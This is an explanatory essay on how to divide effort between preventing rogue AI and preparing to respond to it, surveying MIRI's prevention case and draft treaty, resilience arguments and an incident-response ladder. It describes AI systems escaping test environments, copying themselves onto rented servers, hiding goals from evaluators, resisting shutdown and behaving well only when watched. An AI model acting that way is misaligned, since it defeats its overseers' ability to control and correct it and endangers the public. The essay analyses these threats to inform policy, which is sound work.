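# Dividing effort between preventing rogue AI and preparing to respond to it

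## What is being divided, and why the speed of a crisis matters

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against the intentions of the people who operate it. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders can try to stop anyone from building or releasing such a system, and they can prepare to find, contain and recover from one that escapes. Both kinds of work draw on the same limited money, staff and political attention, and people who study the problem disagree about how to divide them. Some think that preparing for an escape would achieve almost nothing, because a capable enough system would put itself beyond reach before anyone could organise against it. Others expect that many crises would leave time to act, and worry that nobody is ready to use it.

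Both camps worry about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, applies the term to situations in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its framework on the distinction between those two cases. A response plan can help where regaining control is extremely costly, but only measures taken before the crisis can help where it is impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses a broader definition. It requires that human oversight fail to constrain an AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences,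 but not that regaining control be hard. It therefore includes milder incidents, against which response looks more useful.

### Prevention, response, readiness and resilience

Prevention is work that lowers the chance that someone builds a dangerous AI system or loses control of one. It includes measures such as requiring a licence to train the most powerful models, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

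Response starts once a dangerous system is operating, and it includes detecting the system, containing it, shutting it down and repairing the damage. If an AI agent copied itself onto rented servers, a cloud company might first switch off the part of its network where the copies run. Gruetzemacher distinguishes this containment from "threat neutralisation", which removes the system for good. Neutralisation has to come before anyone restores the network, because copies hidden on household devices could start running again as soon as those devices reconnected.

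Readiness means having the capacity to respond before anyone needs it. That capacity includes plans, legal authority, trained staff, equipment and exercises. Somani and colleagues, for example, recommend that AI developers write rules for when and how to escalate an incident, and rehearse them regularly. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines the US federal government, uses "preparedness" to mean nearly the same thing, the ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive threats. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) also treats readiness as something policymakers can start building now.

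Resilience is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. A hospital with backup generators is better off in a blackout whether a storm or a rogue AI brought down the grid. Gruetzemacher points out that resilience can also make a response easier to order, because officials are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown of infrastructure if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can survive it.

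Authors in the field do not share this vocabulary, and the differences can mislead readers. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) covers all extinction risks, from asteroids to engineered pandemics. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) takes its model from climate policy, which distinguishes cutting emissions from adjusting to a warmer world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that superintelligence is the right frame for policy.

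| Authors | Stopping trouble at its source | Acting further along | What "resilience" covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | "Prevention": lowering the chance that a catastrophe strikes at all | "Response": keeping a catastrophe from becoming global, including work done in advance | Humanity's ability to survive and recover after a global catastrophe |
| Bernardi and colleagues | "Capability-modifying interventions": changing which AI capabilities exist and who can get them | "Adaptation": avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, remedying the damage | Society's capacity to adapt: spotting risks, choosing measures, carrying them out |
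| Narayanan and Kapoor | "Nonproliferation": limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI | No separate term; response and recovery sit inside resilience | Lowering the severity of harm, and also the likelihood that a shock leads to harm |

Two authors who both ask for more "resilience" may want quite different things. One example is a programme that hunts for security holes in hospital software before an AI-assisted attacker finds them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, list work of this kind under resilience. In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme it would be defence, which is one part of adaptation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would probably call it prevention, because it stops a catastrophe from starting. They keep "resilience" for things like disaster shelters and secure food production, and note that this is narrower than the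 word's meaning in the United Nations' disaster vocabulary. Their use of "response" is wider than the UN's.

Sources also classify alignment research differently. Bernardi and colleagues' examples of defence include investment in making AI systems act as people wish, even where people cannot supervise them, while Somani and colleagues place alignment among their recommendations for containment. Official documents also use broad categories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes public AI literacy, preparation for biological threats and the development of AI for defensive uses under a single heading for incident response and resilience. A count of spending on "response and resilience" would therefore vary greatly depending on whose headings were used.

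### A fast crisis and a slow one

Suppose an AI agent more capable than the software monitoring it leaves its test environment one evening and copies itself to servers in several countries. It pays for the servers with stolen cryptocurrency and behaves normally wherever staff are looking. Overnight, it breaks into factory robots and other machines that let it act in the physical world. By the time an engineer reports odd network traffic the next morning, shutting down any one site would not stop it. This is a fast scenario, meaning a crisis that becomes irreversible before people can organise a response.

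*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that releasing a single powerful system might leave no way to regain control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden takeover to the Chilean coup of September 1973. Six months before the coup, President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 percent, yet Allende could do little when the armed forces defected. The comparison is limited because people planned and carried out every part of the coup, but it does show that public signs of strength may reveal little about a well-hidden plan.

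In the slow scenario that Bernardi and colleagues describe, institutions hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem cheaper or better than people. Companies give them seats on the board, ministries let them draft policy, and armies let them direct operations. Their work becomes too complicated for human auditors, so the institutions bring in AI auditors as well. After some years nobody can overrule the systems, and if their goals differ from human ones, the harm could be as lasting as in the fast case. But regulators would have had years to remove harmful systems from their roles, and legislatures would have had years to require human approval of important decisions. Bengio and colleagues call this gradual handover passive loss of control, as opposed to active loss of control, in which an AI system itself undermines oversight.

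Active cases can be slow too. Gruetzemacher imagines a swarm of unsophisticated, self-copying agents that spreads across so many cloud servers and consumer devices that it is hard to stamp out. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, judged that the agents of February and March 2026 could not have sustained a rogue deployment (agents running without permission) against a company's determined effort to shut it down, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*. In its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

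The speed of a crisis is different from the speed of AI progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) restates, measures progress by the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence. "Fast" means minutes to days, "moderate" means months to years, and "slow" means decades to centuries. Very rapid progress would make a fast crisis more likely, but either can happen without the other. Interacting AI systems of ordinary ability could set off a failure that unfolds faster than human overseers can respond, much as trading programs cause flash crashes in financial markets. Capability could also leap ahead inside a laboratory while the wider economy hardly changed, and outsiders would then see little until the company decided to deploy its systems.

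The value of a response depends on the response window, the time between the first detectable sign of a crisis and the point after which response no longer works. An asteroid strike is the extreme case. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that nobody can intervene between the impact and the global damage, so all the useful work happens either before the impact or during the survivors' recovery. If every AI crisis were like that, spending on emergency teams would be wasted.

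Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprepared government needs 24 hours to confirm that an AI system has escaped, 36 hours to establish who may lawfully order a shutdown and get the order signed, and 12 hours to carry it out, for a total of 72 hours. A government with rehearsed plans and clear legal authority needs 6, 2 and 12 hours for the same steps, or 20 in total. Both fail if the window for responding is half an hour, and both succeed if it is six months, though the prepared government stops the damage sooner, which can matter a great deal if the damage is growing exponentially. With these numbers, preparation makes the difference between responding in time and responding too late only when the window is between 20 and 72 hours.

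Whether a crisis counts as fast therefore depends partly on how quickly defenders can react, a point Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make about risks in general. Better monitoring lets defenders start responding earlier, because it can detect fainter signs. Security engineering can give them longer to respond by closing the routes through which an AI could make itself impossible to remove. Gruetzemacher also proposes circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt stock trading in a crash, for events that move faster than human decisions. He thinks they are generally unsuitable for the most drastic step, an emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, where a false alarm would itself be a disaster.

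Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A crisis can also disable the means of carrying out a plan, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing instructions for a power cut on a computer. Resilience depends less on the window for acting than response does, since stored food is useful even when every attempt at containment has failed. But resilience has a limit, because an AI system that set out to reach every survivor could also look for the shelters.

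People disagree about how long the window would be. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records speakers who argue that physical and infrastructural limits on AI would give society time to observe, debate and respond. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar objection to scenarios that need physical experiments, but grants that it may not apply to purely digital work.

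### What the budget consists of

The effort being divided includes at least four resources: money, expert staff, legislative time and public attention. No single person controls them all, so treating them as one budget is a simplification. Money is the easiest to count. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation rather than to cutting emissions. A similar figure for AI would be useful, but it would leave out the other three resources, which are also scarce.

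Expert staff are harder to obtain than equipment. The people who can tell whether a model is deceiving its testers are wanted for safety checks before release, and governments would want many of the same people on call in an emergency. A funder could double its grants within a year without doubling the number of these experts. A charity can hire someone to draft a shutdown plan, but only a government can give an official the legal authority to carry it out.

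Measures differ in how much legislative time they need. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, resilience in the United States needs new laws, appropriations, cooperation between agencies and action by many other organisations, whereas the president's administration can impose some nonproliferation measures alone, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry. A government with plenty of money and a deadlocked legislature might therefore find restrictions easier to adopt than resilience, whatever the merits of each. Some response measures are also politically easier than others. Gruetzemacher judges that circuit breakers are politically easy because financial markets and power grids already have them, while preparations for stepwise shutdowns against a hostile AI require authorisation at the national security level.

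Public attention is probably the least predictable of the four. It can surge after an accident and fade before a bill reaches a vote, and campaigns for development limits and for emergency powers may need it in the same months. How quickly institutions can turn attention into decisions also matters. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI-driven change may leave no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

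Some spending serves both prevention and response. A register of large computing clusters would help a licensing authority enforce its rules and help an emergency team find the machines running a rogue system. Such spending reduces the competition between the two but does not remove it, because someone still has to decide whether the next analyst works on licences or emergency plans.

### Where the disagreements lie

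Advocates of prevention would give it almost the whole budget. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that strategies that rely on humans reacting to AIs are unlikely to succeed in the long run. Kapoor and Narayanan instead put response and resilience first and give restrictions on developers a small role. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would usually fund every layer of defence if the budget is large enough.

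Much of the disagreement is factual, especially over whether defenders would have time to act before a crisis became irreversible. Nobody can settle that soon, so people must also work out how to divide a budget when experts dispute the odds. Response capacity resembles insurance, and opinions differ on how much it is worth when it might never be used. Another question is whether prevention or response is now shorter of money and people. Finally, some fear moral hazard, in which people take less care to avoid a loss when something softens its consequences. They suspect that good emergency plans would weaken political support for prevention.

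## The case for putting almost everything into prevention

The fullest case for this division comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that spent about two decades on alignment research before it turned towards policy in 2023. Its main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science and war. In MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI writes about policy and not about shares of a budget, but its argument bears directly on what response is worth. It has four premises:

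1. Developers do not know how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend, so it would probably have other goals.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would hide them until it could win.
3. Once it acted, nobody could stop it or undo the damage, so the first serious failure would be the last.
4. Extinction is so much worse than other harms from AI that it should dominate the decision.

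If all four hold, preparing to respond achieves almost nothing in the cases that matter most, so money, staff and political attention should go to making sure nobody builds such a system.

### Why MIRI expects no second chance

MIRI doubts that developers can choose an AI's goals, because developers grow these systems through training rather than designing them part by part. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, and a system can behave well for reasons its developers never intended. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar that now draws them to junk food.

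A system can pursue almost any goal better if it is still running, so a capable one has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. As long as people can still switch it off, its safest course is to behave well, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. MIRI writes, "A superintelligent adversary will not reveal its full capabilities and telegraph its intentions." It also points to an Anthropic experiment from January 2024, in which a model that had received secret instructions during training kept them from its evaluators and tried, incompetently, to work out when lying would help it get released. Because people gave the model its secret, the experiment does not show that models form secret plans of their own.

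To argue that nobody could stop a superintelligence that did act, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about 200 years of thinking each week. The figure of 10,000 is an illustration based on how fast transistors switch, not a measurement. MIRI grants that physical experiments would slow the scientists down. But it expects them to work like designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations so that they need few real tests, and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes that can multiply quickly. They could also prepare several routes to power at once and would need only one to work. Yudkowsky stated the conclusion in *AGI Ruin* (2022): "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal."

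### Which premise carries the conclusion

The judgement that response is nearly worthless depends on the claim that the first serious failure would be the last. If a superintelligence announced its plans openly but was already too strong to stop, emergency teams would be useless. If a system hid its goals for years but engineers could shut it down within a week of its first hostile act, before it did lasting harm, emergency teams would be very useful. Hiding makes it more likely that people will notice too late, but it does not by itself make response useless. The difficulty of alignment is a reason to want prevention, but it does not settle whether response would work.

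The case for prevention depends on how much of the risk a response could reduce, which an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, and 95 percent of that risk comes from crises that no response could stop. A response programme that halved the remaining risk would lower the total by a quarter of a percentage point. A prevention programme that cost the same and cut every kind of risk by a tenth would lower it by one point. But if response could help with half of the risk, the same response programme would lower the total by 2.5 points. The programmes tie when response can help with a fifth of the risk. The overall chance of catastrophe doesn't affect this ranking, so someone who accepts MIRI's 90 percent and someone who prefers 10 percent should rank the programmes the same way if they agree on the share of the risk that response could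 help with.

David Scott Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal who also runs the nonprofit Evitable, gave extinction the same weight in a January essay. A study of human resilience in the AI age had asked experts what societies should do to cope with change, and Krueger objected that the question took humanity's survival for granted. "All other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct," Krueger wrote, and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

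The sentence is hard to dispute if taken literally, but it does not show that response fails to lower the chance of extinction, because a team that shut down a rogue AI in time would also be preventing extinction. Krueger accepts that measures other than a ban may reduce the risk, though not to an acceptable level. Krueger also thinks humans could lose control gradually, so the call for a ban does not depend on control being lost quickly.

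### What the money would buy

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) turned the argument into a research agenda for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They prefer a path they call "Off Switch and Halt". The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide. The halt is the decision to use it, possibly for decades, until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt doesn't have enough political support now, so they mainly ask governments to build the switch and keep a halt possible.

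A halt could have three stages. Governments would first deal with any immediate emergency, such as a misaligned AI that had copied itself out of its developer's computers and was trying to gain power. They would then pause development for months or years while they set up a long moratorium, which would be the third stage. They could skip the first stage by halting development before anything went wrong. Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three other paths: a race by the US government to build superintelligence first, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. They judge the risk of losing control to be low only under a halt.

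*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to implement a halt. The treaty bases its training limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It also limits how many AI chips anyone may gather without supervision, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

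| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved techniques only |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
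| Clusters with the power of more than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in declared facilities open to monitoring |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the leading edge in August 2025, took about three times the maximum number of operations to train. The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small unsupervised cluster could therefore train a modest model, but training a banned one would be impractical.

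Governments would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could locate data centres with 10,000 chips or more, but think finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. The council that approves these inspections would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by having both governments run their own verification with satellites and other intelligence, and by protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum.

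If a country broke the rules, others would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the treaty would authorise them to sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. They would have to state publicly what they were targeting and what would make them stop. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think clear terms make the threat a better deterrent.

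The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Critics think restrictions on AI are brittle, and Scher and colleagues identify one way theirs could fail. They cite an estimate that the number of computing operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, four more years of research would let 16 chips do in nine days what now takes them two years. Governments would then have to lower the limits until they were trying to monitor ordinary consumer computers. They would check for banned research by interviewing scientists and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, which makes this monitoring more plausible than it may sound.

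They acknowledge that the plan would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, end the American lead and create powers that governments could abuse. They also expect a partial halt to gain little time. The United States might gain about six months by stopping alone, and a pact with China might last a couple of years if the two countries did not enforce it elsewhere. In 2025 they judged that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could change that. If developers had already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control how people used existing systems as well as ban new training, and this would require more intrusive monitoring.

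### If people had years with near-human systems

The claim that the first serious failure would be the last is most convincing if AI goes from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority very quickly. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, defend the claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A review in Lawfare objects that the book leaves open what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The philosopher William MacAskill, responding to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also expects AI to greatly speed up AI research, but doubts that it will lead straight to "godlike superintelligence".

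If people lived with near-human systems for several years, they would see failures they could survive. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) collected earlier statements of this hope. The AI researcher Sam Marks thought systems might try to deceive people before they were good at it, giving developers chances to correct the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested that developers might catch AI systems attempting to take over. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, expected ordinary trial and error to provide a lot of useful feedback.

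Yudkowsky's defenders in the same discussion reply that people would learn something from such failures, but perhaps not enough. A weak system with no real chance of seizing power may behave quite differently from a strong one that has the chance. Slow progress also doesn't guarantee that people will have long to respond. One commenter cited the Mars Observer spacecraft, in which vapour built up for 11 months without any sensor registering a problem. A rogue AI that spent years quietly gathering resources might leave defenders as little time to act as one that became powerful overnight.

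MIRI adds that a shutdown could become harder over time. As businesses and governments come to depend on AI, they will lose more by switching it off, and clear evidence of danger may not create the political will to accept that loss. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that humanity will rally as the risk rises, a hope they attribute to Google's chief executive. They observe in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* that people in industry expect governments to solve the problem, while people in politics expect engineers to. Defenders might not gain a technical advantage over time either. Scher and colleagues expect AI to help attackers in some fields where defence is extremely difficult, possibly including biological weapons.

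These replies show that a few extra years would not guarantee an effective response, but not that response would be nearly worthless. MIRI says that the first systems to plot against their evaluators are bad at it. It worries that observers will see these clumsy attempts and dismiss the danger, but a prepared team can investigate any attempt that observers can see. Barnett and Scher assume that AI will go from about human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and perhaps much faster. The slower end of that range would leave years to detect and contain flawed systems. In the invented example above, response did better than prevention once it could help with more than a fifth of the risk. A slow transition could therefore undermine the case for spending almost everything on prevention even if most crises remained unsurvivable, though prevention could still deserve the larger share.

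### The off switch is partly a response tool

MIRI's own proposal includes a good deal of preparation to respond. MIRI recommends the off switch partly because it would help with limited accidents, such as a flood of misinformation from bots during a public health emergency, or AI systems that get stuck in loops with one another and slow down the internet. It warns that without a switch, legal challenges and disputes over jurisdiction would delay any reaction. Officials would prepare for such cases by setting up a chain of command in advance.

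The overlap is even clearer in the research agenda. Barnett and Scher mark how to design an emergency response plan as one of their most important questions. They also ask how the world could shut down a capable AI that had escaped, whether there are several independent ways to switch off a data centre, and whether the cyber and defence agencies of different countries should train together. They are interested partly because an emergency could act as a warning shot, a limited accident that alerts people to a larger danger, but only if humanity survives it.

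They answer the objection by saying that emergency measures alone are "insufficient". Shutting down one rogue AI would not stop another company from building the next, so they want the response to lead into a halt. This is a good reason to connect emergency plans to limits on development, but not to leave the plans unfunded. A funder who followed the agenda closely would spend more on response than "almost everything into prevention" implies.

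The off switch would still not cover everything a response requires. The treaty concentrates on large clusters, which are easier to watch and, as Scher and colleagues note, easier to disable. It leaves smaller ones largely unmonitored. Gruetzemacher's swarm of self-copying agents could keep running on machines below the limit after every declared data centre had been shut down. Finding those copies and restoring the services they had damaged would take people and plans that a register of large clusters does not provide.

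## The case for putting response and resilience first

Three independent arguments favour a much larger role for response and resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limits on who can obtain powerful AI would break easily and weaken other defences. Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on development to become less practical as training gets cheaper. Gruetzemacher thinks resilience is politically easier to achieve than a pause, and that it could make it possible to recover from some crises that would otherwise be hopeless. Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risk, whereas Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside limits on AI models and do not say which deserves more effort.

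### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust limits

Nonproliferation aims to keep powerful AI in few hands. Governments could pursue it by restricting exports of advanced chips, requiring licences to build or distribute powerful models, or banning developers from publishing a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that states and rich organisations can easily afford the training. Malicious actors could ignore a licensing rule, and governments would have to monitor more and more computers as training became cheaper.

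Nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to avoid. They see no comparable physical bottleneck in AI. MIRI's draft treaty assumes there is one, because training a leading model takes large clusters of specialised chips that inspectors could find. Both could be right for a while, because chips are a serious obstacle to training the largest models but a smaller one to matching last year's.

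Critics call restricting access brittle because a country that relies on it has no other protection if thieves steal a model's weights or a researcher finds a much cheaper way to train one. Resilience spreads protection over many places, so one breach does not undo the rest. A hospital that has fixed the security flaws in its software is safer no matter who has the model. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can catch a dangerous one whether or not AI helped to design it.

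Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions harm other defences. With fewer developers, more products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws. Computer worms in the 2000s spread widely for a similar reason, because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Only the staff of a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. Developers who trusted central control more than they trusted users might also let the model decide what is safe, and give it private data such as a user's search history to help it decide. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such designs give AI systems more autonomy and access, which is what people fear about superintelligence.

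### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) called the 2025 essay one of the wisest pieces of writing about AI, but asked what would follow if it was wrong. He contrasted it with the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. No earlier technology has done that. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, and that governments may therefore have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

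They reply that such "extraordinary" intervention should have to meet a high bar. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They also expect restrictions to escalate. To keep a capability out of the wrong hands, a government would have to restrict openly published models, then access to the models that companies run for customers, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. The US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed those restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

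Kapoor and Narayanan's most concrete claim is that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access to the best models delays the spread of a dangerous capability by only those few months. A short delay can still be useful. If hospitals need three months to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find, a four-month delay would protect them, but a two-month delay would leave them exposed for a month. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this logic for voluntary testing before release, which they think could give defenders time to prepare.

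The estimate is weaker evidence against MIRI's proposal, because it measures how quickly followers copy leaders who keep advancing. If every country stopped training larger models, followers could catch up with the leaders but would have to break the ban to overtake them. Breaking the ban to do so would get easier each year as training got cheaper, which is why Scher and colleagues want to ban research that lowers the cost.

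### Four groups of resilience policy

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This is partly because they think nobody can attach meaningful probabilities to AI catastrophes. They sort resilience policies into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Narayanan and Kapoor's view if superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
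| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, equitable labour markets | Still helpful |
| Building the capacity to make policy and defences | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government | Still helpful |
| Defences that suit any future | Early warning systems, AI tools for defenders, protection for whistleblowers | Still helpful |
| Spreading AI and the authority over it | Open release of models, wide access to AI for defence, several competing regulators | Might make control harder |

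They advise governments to pursue the policies in the last row cautiously and to be ready to change course. A legislature could merge competing regulators again, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. Open release would also weaken the off switch that MIRI wants, since copies could run on machines outside any registered data centre. Besides competing for money, the two camps conflict here because a measure that one counts as a defence would disable the other's.

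The case for open release depends on noticing in time that AI has stopped behaving like a normal technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement. If a government spotted the discontinuity only after developers had published the relevant model, it could do little about the model's release.

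### Adapting as training gets cheaper

Bernardi and colleagues accept that limits on AI models reduce risk, but expect them to reach a smaller share of developers as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years and $10,000 in eight. A licensing authority can supervise five companies but not every small business and hobbyist, and Bernardi and colleagues think it would be undesirable to try.

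They add that the problem arises when a rule covers every model above a fixed level of ability, and that a rule covering only the most capable models at any given time may remain workable, because few developers can afford to train those. If the first system able to escape human control is also one of the most capable in the world, regulators would know roughly where to look. Falling costs would become the larger problem later, when many other developers could build equally capable systems.

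Their framework divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a risky way, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Limits on models target development and spread. Adaptation takes these as given and targets the later steps: avoidance makes the risky use less likely, defence stops it from causing the initial harm, and remedy reduces the damage afterwards.

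Bernardi and colleagues apply this to companies, ministries and armies that gradually hand decisions to AI systems. The risky use is growing reliance on those systems, and the initial harm occurs when they make high-stakes decisions that no human can effectively oversee. For avoidance, lawmakers could keep AI out of certain roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of a new drug. For defence, they could require a human decision before a nuclear launch, as a US bill proposed in 2023, and auditors could check important decisions before anyone acts on them. As a remedy, a government agency could remove a harmful AI system from an executive role, and institutions could pool incident reports to find patterns that none of them would see alone.

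Only the remedies respond to a loss of control that has already happened. Barring AI from a role and requiring human approval both lower the chance of losing control, so they count as prevention in the sense used so far. Someone persuaded by this example might therefore spend quite a lot on prevention, but more of it on rules for the institutions that use AI than on limits for the companies that build it.

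Road safety is a precedent for the idea. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew. Seatbelts, airbags, enforced speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped. But drivers and lawmakers had decades to learn from crashes that societies could survive. Bernardi and colleagues recognise that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage could be irreversible. They recommend that companies release their most advanced models in stages to give society time to adapt, which itself limits how AI spreads.

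### Turning impossible crises into costly ones

Gruetzemacher deals more directly with a system that resists human control. The taxonomy divides crises that are extremely costly, but not impossible, to reverse into two kinds. In adversarial incidents, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. In accidental ones, control fails because systems interact too fast or people depend on them too much. Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers that reset quickly, while adversarial incidents call for deliberate, graduated steps, each of which stays in force until investigators confirm that the threat is gone.

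The ladder has three classes of measure. Class 0 stays within a single data centre, Class 1 restricts computing clusters, networks or robots more widely, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power. The right class depends on how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself. A capable AI that has just escaped still relies on computers that defenders can identify, so quick action at a low class might be enough. Once the same system has backup copies and money of its own, stopping it may take a much more destructive response.

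A ladder is useless in a crisis that nobody could reverse, and MIRI dismisses response because of such crises. Gruetzemacher proposes making fewer crises irreversible. Experts would list the situations in which humans could not regain control, and engineers would then remove the conditions that allow them. Robots, for example, could contain hardware that stops them unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from a site under human control. An AI that seized a million such robots would lose them when the authorisations lapsed, unless it also obtained the keys. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack could bypass.

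The principle is that defenders do not have to outthink a superintelligence if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. If those limits closed off the reliable routes to a takeover, the AI would have to try less certain ones, such as persuading the people who hold the keys, and might expose itself. Gruetzemacher hopes that a lower chance of success would also deter a system from trying, but notes that a system that expects to be replaced might take the risk anyway.

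In the earlier example with invented numbers, response could help with only a twentieth of the risk, and prevention reduced the risk four times as much for the same price. If hardening robots and power stations let response help with a quarter of the risk, the same response programme would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1.25 percentage points, compared with one point for prevention. This comparison leaves out the cost of the hardening, which could be large.

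Gruetzemacher calls resilience highly tractable because security engineering can begin now, whereas a pause is politically contentious and alignment remains technically uncertain. This is more plausible for measures that resemble existing ones, such as circuit breakers and emergency food supplies, than for hardware locks on robots. Many of the measures may have little effect unless most countries adopt them, and Gruetzemacher is unsure which organisation could manage the work. Tighter regulation of technologies with both civilian and military uses could also close off routes to a takeover, but he expects it to meet more political resistance.

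### Buterin's case for defensive technology

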